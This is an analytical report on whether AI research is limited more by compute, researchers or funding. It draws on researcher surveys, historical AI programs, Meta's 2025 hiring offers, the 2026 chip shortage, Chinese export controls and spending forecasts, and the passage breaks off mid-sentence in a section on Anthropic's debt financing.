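Researchers know when they are short of chips or colleagues, and asking them costs much less than running an experiment. In June 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what they would pay for first if their project's budget doubled. 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy computing, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

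### The CSET survey

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues ran the survey and published the results in *Resource Democratization* (2024). They had email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so if they wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

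Respondents also rated how important different inputs had been to their most significant recent project. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to 90% of them, large amounts of compute to 52%, and unique data to 51%. These ratings are little guide to what more of each input would add, since almost any project would fail without skilled people, even one that already has enough of them. The budget question comes closer to measuring the value of an extra dollar, although respondents gave only their first choice and not how much they would spend on it.

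Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of limited compute in the previous two years. Compute shortages may therefore affect how researchers do a project more than whether they do it.

Nearly half the academics used only their institution's own machines, which were already paid for, so a larger project budget would naturally make them think of hiring. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, give an idea of how project costs divide between compute and people. They studied papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four chips, and the median project had four contributors and took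 123 days. Running four chips continuously for that long would cost about $24,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Four full-time contributors would cost $81,000 at $60,000 each per year (an invented figure). Compute would then be 23% of the total, compared with 80% at MiniMax.

### Universities and frontier laboratories

In the CSET survey, academics spent less money on computing than industry researchers, though the two groups reported similar chip-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. Academics more often said their needs had outgrown their access, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would hold back their future work.

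This comparison counts an hour on an old graphics card the same as an hour on the latest data center chip. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they trusted chip-hours more than dollars because more people could report them, and because a researcher may record a university's own machines as free. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which takes the type of chip into account, found that the median computing capacity reported in papers on language processing rose almost 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, and that papers with industry involvement reported more capacity.

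Many academics still have little computing hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 of them in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical figure was also four chips and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that academics at a National Science Foundation workshop complained of long queues, which slow debugging, and of shortages before conference deadlines. Published papers can also understate the hardware a project needed. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46% of the authors had used more chips than the paper indicated, often for experiments they left out.

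The CSET survey is a poor guide to frontier laboratories. Respondents who used more compute worried more about getting enough and more often put it first in their budgets, but the highest group in that analysis started at about 50,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Most of the 120 industry respondents worked for companies with more than 500 employees, which could be banks or carmakers rather than AI laboratories. If concern about compute keeps rising with use, laboratory staff should feel the shortage of chips much more than the average respondent did, though that is a long extrapolation.

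The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the choice between hiring and buying compute has changed since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. A manager at OpenAI can now get some programming done by running more agents, where in 2022 they would have had to hire a programmer, so a shortage of engineers can turn into a shortage of chips.

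### A decade with half the money

AI Impacts has asked researchers about funding directly. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, it asked authors at leading machine learning conferences to imagine that one input to AI research had been scarcer over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. The funding question supposed that academic and industry laboratories had received half as much money, so that an average laboratory with $20 million a year would have had $10 million. These are the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022):

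| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware prices fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Funding tied for third in estimated effect on machine learning progress in 2016 and came fourth in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 hardware prices again had the largest estimated effect, researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest, and funding was in between. Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016. The later surveys had 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, though each respondent saw only some of the questions.

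An answer about halving an input implies an elasticity, if the elasticity stays the same over the whole change:

elasticity = ln(change in pace) ÷ ln(change in input)

In 2022 the median respondent thought that with half the funding, progress would have been 65% as great. This implies an elasticity of progress with respect to funding of ln 0.65 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.42 for researcher effort.

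These answers are hard to reconcile. At unchanged prices, half the funding would have meant half the researchers, half the chips and half the work on data. Halving funding should therefore cause at least as large a loss as halving the work on data alone, but the median estimates in 2022 were 35% for funding and 50% for data. Respondents may have assumed that chips would have been cheaper and salaries lower in a poorer field, or that laboratories would have cut waste first. Or they may have answered each question without considering how the inputs relate.

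Hardware also ranked first partly because of how the questions were worded. By the end of the imagined decade, computing would have cost four times as much as it really did, whereas the other questions only halved an input. If spending had stayed constant and prices had fallen steadily, researchers would have had 61% less compute over the whole decade. The median answer of 60% is what someone would give if they thought progress was proportional to compute.

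The 2016 questions came with sample answers, which may have influenced people who were unsure. The samples were 75% and 20% for hardware and 50% and 20% for researcher effort, while for funding the only sample was 20%. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. Even so, in 2023 Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood. An answer of 100% would mean that the field would have made no progress on half its budget.

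An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked experts about having more of an input instead of less. Unlimited computing was expected to at least double the rate of progress by 51% of them, while the other 49% expected a smaller gain. With equal weights on compute and labor, their answers imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 0.5.

### Interviews about unlimited labor

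*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 about the opposite case, in which labor is abundant. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had joined their company, raising research labor 900-fold. The copies would run on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

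Most of the five said the main bottleneck would be the compute and time needed to run experiments. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. They thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected 60 years to take three.

If 900 times the labor doubles the pace, the elasticity is 0.10, and if it raises the pace 20-fold, the elasticity is 0.44. These are averages over an enormous change in labor, and they fit two very different accounts of research equally well. In the first, the Cobb-Douglas case, labor has a constant weight of 10 to 44%. A weight of 20%, MiniMax's share for research staff, would give a 3.9-fold speedup. In the second, labor and compute have equal weight today and σ is between 0.5 and 0.93. Hiring would then be a good use of money now and would become less useful only as labor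 outgrew the supply of chips. The interviews can't show which account is right, which matters to a laboratory deciding whether to add 50 researchers.

The scenario also makes a compute bottleneck hard to avoid. The interviewers assumed there was no shortage of labor, so something else had to be scarce. CSET's respondents were describing projects with the staff they actually had, so they could complain more about people than about compute without contradicting the interviews.

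The five interviewees disagreed widely about how far a laboratory could work around the bottleneck. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while another said tenfold. Estimates of the gain from allocating chips and staff better ranged from 5% to 100-fold. Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

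Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a broader group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in five. These counts don't show how severe each limit is, and most of the discussion was about future systems. One laboratory researcher said human time was currently "a very key constraint on progress".

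Another participant, who used to work at a frontier company, suggested that once AI systems could do research, $100,000 of compute might produce as much of it as $1 million in salaries. If that were already true, the gap could persist only because the laboratory couldn't buy more chips.

### Two guesses about compute

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team as saying that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This implies an elasticity of ln 5 ÷ ln 10, or 0.70. In an online discussion of small-scale experiments, someone else guessed that cutting compute fivefold, with the same human researchers, would halve the speed of algorithmic progress, which implies an elasticity of ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 0.43.

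The two guesses may be compatible. The Gemini researcher was talking about giving more compute to a whole program, which could also use the extra chips to train larger models. The other guess is about having less compute and covers only algorithms. The elasticity may differ between adding compute and removing it. A research function with 55% of the weight on compute and a σ of 2.4 would produce both answers. That σ is close to the 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu got from one of their two models, but the match isn't confirmation, because a function with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two guesses.

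Neither guess is strong evidence. The Gemini researcher added "or something like that", and an answer of four or six times instead of five would have changed the elasticity to 0.60 or 0.78. The second guess came from a calculation that assumed a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of about 0.5 on compute, so converting it back into an elasticity mostly recovers that exponent.

The same person estimated that the fivefold cut would make progress 3.5 times slower if AI systems did all the research, which implies an elasticity of 0.78. The cut would then reduce the number of AI researchers as well as experiments. Guesses made before and after laboratories started to rely on agents may therefore differ even if experiments are just as important.

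A compute elasticity of 0.70 doesn't establish Inference Magazine's conclusion that laboratories have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. With constant returns, the elasticity for researchers is 0.30, so extra money is better spent on chips only if compute takes less than 70% of the research budget.

### Who gets asked

People tend to name the shortage they run into. Researchers who share a cluster would each get more chips if they had fewer colleagues, so it is sensible for them to ask for more compute even if their laboratory would gain from hiring. A professor with idle machines and no graduate students would ask for more people. CSET's respondents seem to have separated their own needs from those of the field. When CSET asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that compute had, a higher share than for any other factor, but only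 about a fifth would have bought more of it first.

Researchers also adapt to the resources they have. One CSET respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this for years will rarely abandon a project for lack of chips, and a survey will miss projects that nobody proposed because they were obviously unaffordable. Other researchers may have moved to industry to get chips, which would leave university samples with the people who need them least.

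The answers also depend on who is paying. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 people chose computing and 148 chose technical staff, although hiring had been the most popular use of their own budgets. Grants, which recipients can spend on either, were the most popular choice, with 325.

Nearly all these questions leave out prices. Based on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, ten times the compute would have cost the company at least $100 billion in 2025, and few researchers would have had that figure in mind when they compared the extra compute with a few more colleagues. The people who set budgets know the prices, the length of the queue for chips and the number of unfilled jobs, but none of these surveys targeted them. Cunningham and colleagues have proposed asking managers instead. But managers would have their own bias, since an executive raising money for data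 centers has good reason to say the company is short of chips.

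## Sudden changes in budgets and supplies

When a budget or the supply of an input changes abruptly, outsiders can observe what happens to research instead of asking people to imagine it. Other things usually change at the same time, so judging the effect requires knowing what those were and what the money bought.

### Three public programs

In 1973 the Science Research Council, the main funder of academic AI research in Britain, published a review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill. He saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in work on general-purpose robots. He argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then withdrew much of its support, and sizeable AI groups survived at only a few universities. Edinburgh lost its funding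 for Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

The sums were small, and some of the research moved abroad instead of stopping. Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States, where he co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was also cutting open-ended AI work in the 1970s, so the United States is not a clean comparison. Britain reversed course in 1983 with the Alvey program, which put £350 million into computing research over five years, £200 million of it public. Most of its AI money went to expert systems, in which programmers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. These systems did not produce the general abilities that Lighthill had found missing.

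Alvey was partly a reply to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million. Researchers on loan from Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi and other companies built parallel computers for logic programming, in which the machine derives conclusions from facts and rules. The largest prototype had 512 processors. The project produced much of the planned hardware, but not the conversing and translating machines that the planners had hoped for. Ordinary workstations were also improving so fast that few customers wanted a specialized machine.

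DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, parallel computers, vision and speech software, and three demonstration projects: a self-driving vehicle, a fighter pilot's assistant and a battle-planning system for the Navy. In their 2002 history *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman blame much of the program's disappointing results on a failure to connect these parts, since the demonstrations needed the software and the software needed faster computers. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut the AI budget because he thought the field was short of new ideas. The parallel computers had a more lasting effect because they influenced the design of supercomputers.

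Japan's project bought roughly what it had planned to buy, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for its disappointing results. Its machines were the wrong purchase because they reasoned quickly from rules that people still had to write.

Neural networks were a better idea, and they were already available and cheap. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network trained on simulated pictures of roads, steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-meter path at half a meter per second. But a manager who had spent the whole Strategic Computing budget on neural networks would probably have been disappointed too. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, cost about $16 million, so $1 billion would have bought about 60 of them. Their combined peak speed would have been less than a thousandth of one H100's, although the Cray did its arithmetic more precisely.

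No plausible budget could have made up for such high computing prices. Funding therefore probably had little effect on progress in those decades, for reasons that no longer hold. Laboratories now have a method that improves with more computing, so the three programs are a poor guide to what a sudden cut or increase in funding would do today.

### When extra money goes into pay

Research money may also go to higher salaries. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, points out that if the number of researchers is fixed, extra spending on them only raises their pay. A single employer can still hire more researchers by outbidding others, but this doesn't increase the number in the field.

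Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* using US survey data on the wages of scientific staff. He found that a significant fraction of increased government research spending went into higher pay, and that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high as a result. During the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer quotes, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists rose by the same 11%, it paid for only 4.5% more work by physicists.

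The pattern across professions makes it less likely that pay rose for some unrelated reason. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained from federal spending between 1968 and 1994, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not. Computer makers without federal contracts also had to pay their electrical engineers more. Goolsbee concludes that public research money directly crowds out private research.

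More recent evidence suggests that the supply of researchers responds even less than it used to. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, linked American inventors to the stock market value of their patents. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in it rose by 0.14%. For 1996 to 2019 alone the figure was 0.07%, so doubling the value of patents would attract about 5% more inventors. However, a patent's value to a company is only a rough stand-in for what the inventor earns.

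Supply does respond over longer periods. Romer reports that American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural sciences and engineering in the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995, and that foreign students accounted for most of the increase. The annual number grew about 50% in nine years. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 alone.

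Goolsbee's finding applies much less to a field that spends most of its money on chips. Suppose every laboratory doubles its budget, the number of researchers stays fixed, and chips are available at a constant price. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a field that spends 80% on compute, as MiniMax did in 2025, would get 74% more research effort. Universities in the 1990s spent 5 to 7% of their research money on equipment. If all the rest had gone to pay, doubling the budget would have raised effort by about 4%.

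### Meta's hiring offers

In 2025 Meta tried to take the lead in AI by hiring researchers away from other laboratories. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed in April, and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, advised Mark Zuckerberg that he needed a small number of exceptional people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and put Wang in charge of its new Superintelligence Labs.

The offers that followed reached $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's foundation models group, reportedly got more than $200 million. The median salary for research scientists at Meta was about $400,000 before shares and bonuses, Fortune (2025) reported.

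Accounts differ on what the most famous figure, $100 million, refers to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees that the amount was some recruits' total compensation, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

These sums are less surprising when compared with spending on hardware. A $300 million package spread over four years costs $75 million a year, which would rent about 4,300 H100s around the clock at $2 per chip-hour. If a researcher influences how a laboratory uses $10 billion of computing a year, improving that use by 0.75% would pay for the package. It is unclear whether Meta could tell in advance which researchers would achieve this.

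OpenAI responded by promising quarterly bonuses for two years to about 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, according to People Matters. The publication reported that the bonuses came to several million dollars each for top researchers. If the average was $1 million (an invented figure), OpenAI would spend $1 billion without gaining any researchers, much like Goolsbee's computer makers.

Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called matching them unfair and said many of his staff had turned Meta down. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those rates mostly cover the time before the offers, so they are better evidence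 of whom Meta could tempt than of the offers' effect.

By late 2026 Meta had largely caught up. It released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full in October, about 15 months after launching the new laboratory. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' capabilities index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In November, a small Meta model matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on the index at a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

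Hiring alone can't explain Meta's progress. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025 (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). It also started renting chips from outside cloud companies and rebuilt its research team from scratch. Fifty people on $75 million a year each would cost $3.75 billion, less than 3% of that capital expenditure, though much of the hardware serves Meta's advertising and feeds. The episode is good evidence that a rich company can get close to the frontier quickly by buying computing power and hiring researchers at the same time, but it provides almost no evidence about which spending mattered most.

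Some of the recruits have since left. Jiahui Yu, one of eleven people Zuckerberg named when he launched the laboratory, left in August 2026 after about 14 months, and Pang had also left, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业* (2026). Andrew Tulloch, who had at first turned down a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion, left in September, after Muse launched, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). If pay accrues evenly over four years, someone who leaves after 14 months collects 29% of it, so Meta may well have paid less than the headline sums.

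Meta was still recruiting from rivals that August, when it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines and then returned (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Moves like these may put people where they are more productive, and high pay may eventually draw students into the field. In the meantime, they mostly shift researchers from one laboratory to another, so a forecaster who counted Meta's pay bill as new research effort for the whole field would greatly overestimate the increase.

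### The computing shortage of 2026

Buying chips is normally easier than hiring researchers, but in the spring of 2026 chips ran short. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic had also lowered the default for how much the model thinks, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions.

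Demand for AI had outgrown the supply of hardware. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold. At those rates, if supply and demand were equal at the start of a year, demand would be roughly three times supply by the end.

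Anthropic eased its shortage of computing power by renting spare capacity from a competitor. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built to train its Grok models. It also rented part of the neighboring Colossus 2. The fee is $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

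Fortune (2026) reported that the deal gave Anthropic access to about 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts within the month. As a result, Anthropic quickly doubled the five-hour limits for its coding product on most paid plans and stopped lowering limits at peak hours for individual subscribers.

Anthropic probably paid a high price to get the compute quickly. At the full rate, the rent is $3.75 billion a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the rent would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if it covered only that site. It would be about $3.10 if it covered everything in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at the end of 2025. The true figure could be lower because SpaceX is expanding Colossus 2, but Epoch AI also suspects a large premium. If Anthropic classes the rental as short-term, it makes up 75% of the company's $5 billion bill for short-term compute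 in the third quarter.

The deal moved existing chips from one company to another. They were available because Grok wasn't using all of the data center's capacity. One analyst in Fortune (2026) estimated Grok's annualized revenue at less than $1 billion, when Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion. xAI may still have had useful experiments to run. It was training its next model at Colossus 2, and SpaceX may have valued $15 billion a year more than what its own researchers could have done with the chips.

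New hardware takes much longer, because each supplier depends on others that are also at capacity. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, told Scientific American that a chip factory needs to run at about 80% of capacity to survive, so TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, won't build one just because a customer is optimistic. Memory makers lack clean-room space, and the few companies that can build chip factories are fully booked. Data centers need gas turbines, for which demand had been flat for a decade. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but its customers were still asking for more.

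In the short run, a chip shortage does little to change how much the big cloud companies spend. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from past trends that their capital expenditures would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Prices for chip time rose by about 30% over the first months of the year, as laboratories competed for hardware that had been ordered long before.

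The laboratories also had reason not to order more, because they have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI, which had bought more aggressively, said it would double its limits.

The shortage affected research too. A source told Axios that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours. This scheduling does little harm if training can wait until night, but it does more if researchers need results during the day to decide what to try next. No laboratory has published figures on how many experiments it postponed in 2026, so the episode provides plenty of evidence about prices but very little about how much a change in compute affects the rate of progress.

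### Chinese laboratories under export rules

Chinese laboratories have faced a longer shortage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, to comply with the first version of the rules, but a revision a year later banned its sale to China as well. The US government stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 it said it would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use domestic designs, so they have still had substantial hardware, though less than they wanted.

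Some of them are also short of money. OpenAI spent about 32 times as much on research and development per half-year in 2025 as MiniMax did in the first half of 2026, so MiniMax would trail OpenAI in hardware even without export rules.

Richer Chinese companies are a better test of the theory's account of rationed chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Justin Lin, then technical lead of its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research. Both men had an interest in explaining why they were behind, but their complaints fit the theory.

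Chinese models are nevertheless close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind in early December.

A four-month lag is much shorter than the theory predicts for an isolated laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute, and learns nothing from anyone else. If compute has a weight of 70% in research effort, the laboratory's research effort is a fifth of the leader's. With a return to research of 1, its algorithmic efficiency is also a fifth of the leader's. Its final runs are a tenth of the size, so its models get a fiftieth of the leader's training, measured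 by operations times efficiency. If the leader triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute every year, the laboratory is about 19 months behind. At the same rate of growth, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3-fold.

Some part of that calculation must be wrong for China, most likely the assumption that its laboratories are isolated. They can learn from published papers and from American models' outputs. Being late explains little of the 32-fold difference in spending, because if the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, waiting four months cuts it by only 37%.

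Clever engineering is another possibility. DeepSeek got more out of each chip by using 8-bit arithmetic, the kind of saving a chip shortage might encourage. But it published the method, and American laboratories can use it on far more hardware, so it should not close the gap for long. The computing gap may also be smaller than tenfold for the best-equipped Chinese companies, especially if they rent chips abroad.

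Export rules are not the only thing that puts a laboratory behind, since some companies with plenty of chips do worse than some with too few. Raschka placed the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier, although Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Amazon may have fallen behind because of its choice of researchers or how much of its hardware it gave to the project.

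Benchmarks may also overstate the progress of laboratories that train on the outputs of others' models, because imitation can transfer the skills that tests measure more easily than it transfers broad knowledge. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer operations.

If hardware were the main constraint, the gap should widen as American laboratories add computing power faster than Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's later figure is smaller, but he used a different index, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The evidence so far fits a hardware limit that puts Chinese laboratories months rather than years behind, provided they can keep learning from laboratories that have the chips.

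## Forecasts: how long spending can grow, and what follows if it slows

Forecasters who expect more computing to produce better AI have to estimate who will pay for it and for how long. Early forecasts assumed a fixed path for spending. In later ones, spending rises as AI becomes more valuable. This is closer to what has happened, but it makes any forecast of budgets depend on a forecast of AI progress.

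### Cotra's spending path

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much computation training such an AI would take, and then when a developer could afford it. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this amount would then double roughly every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. On this path a single run would cost $100 billion by around 2040.

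Her figure for 2025 was about right. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, probably cost about $390 million to train, and possibly as much as $1.2 billion. Her projection has fit less well since then. It implies a training run of about $1.4 billion in 2026, but Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million at typical rental prices.

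Total spending has grown much faster than Cotra forecast. In her forecast, spending doubles every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples every year and OpenAI's triples. A budget grows 100-fold in a little over three years at Anthropic's rate and in 13 years at Cotra's. Her forecast covered only the final training run, and laboratories turned out to spend most of their research money on experiments. Her slower rate could still be right as an average up to 2040, since nobody can quadruple spending every year for that long.

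### Letting budgets respond to progress

Cotra's spending path stays the same however well AI products sell. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) instead models spending that grows at a moderate rate until AI can do a noticeable share of the economy's work, then faster as companies and governments see what it is worth. In the model, a developer can enlarge its biggest training run quickly at first by taking chips from other uses, but later it has to wait for the industry to make more. With AI also taking over research, Davidson's central estimate was about three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

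Investors have funded AI laboratories because of what they expect AI to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Laboratories still raised enormous sums in that period. Spending can therefore rise before AI has much economic effect, and it can fall if expectations change, even while the models keep improving.

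Davidson has since developed the idea with three economists. Cunningham and colleagues build on that work to model a loop in which better AI brings in revenue or investment, which pays for the next improvement. The strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 10% more training compute and data eventually raise a laboratory's revenue by 6%, and the laboratory increases its purchases in proportion, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Each round of growth is then smaller than the last, and the process fades.

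However, several loops run at once, and Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than one. In the first loop, extra revenue buys training compute and data. In a second, it pays for experiments and research agents, which improve the algorithms. In a third, more capable AI helps with research directly, even if revenue doesn't change. If the second and third loops had strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, to use made-up numbers, adding the first loop's 0.6 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate even though no single loop could sustain it.

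Nobody has measured the feedback loops that run through revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was a little over four times as high. But better algorithms also contributed to that revenue, and some of it came from customers who switched from other laboratories. The loop is weaker for the whole field than for one successful company, because a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic adds to one research budget and subtracts from another. Chips also become more expensive when every laboratory has more money, as they did in 2026.

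### Research feedback on its own

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate only for the loop that runs through research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. If the return to research is 1, those seven points would have to triple research effort to produce the next tripling of efficiency, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

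The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. They conclude that research feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

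The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to research. If outsiders have overestimated recent training runs by a factor of four, the return is 1.4 and the threshold falls to 11%. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list imply returns from 0.4 to 2.1, and so thresholds from 38% down to 7%. With a return of 2.1, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

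### Borrowing against future revenue

If research feedback can't sustain progress by itself, growth depends on money from outside the laboratories, including from lenders, who have become an important source. Epoch AI took Anthropic as a test case for whether lenders would provide enough. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced almost $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, more than five times that revenue. Lenders agreed to much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

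The largest part is the $34.5 billion for the Google chips that Anthropic is leasing. The company that owns the chips borrows on three sets of terms:

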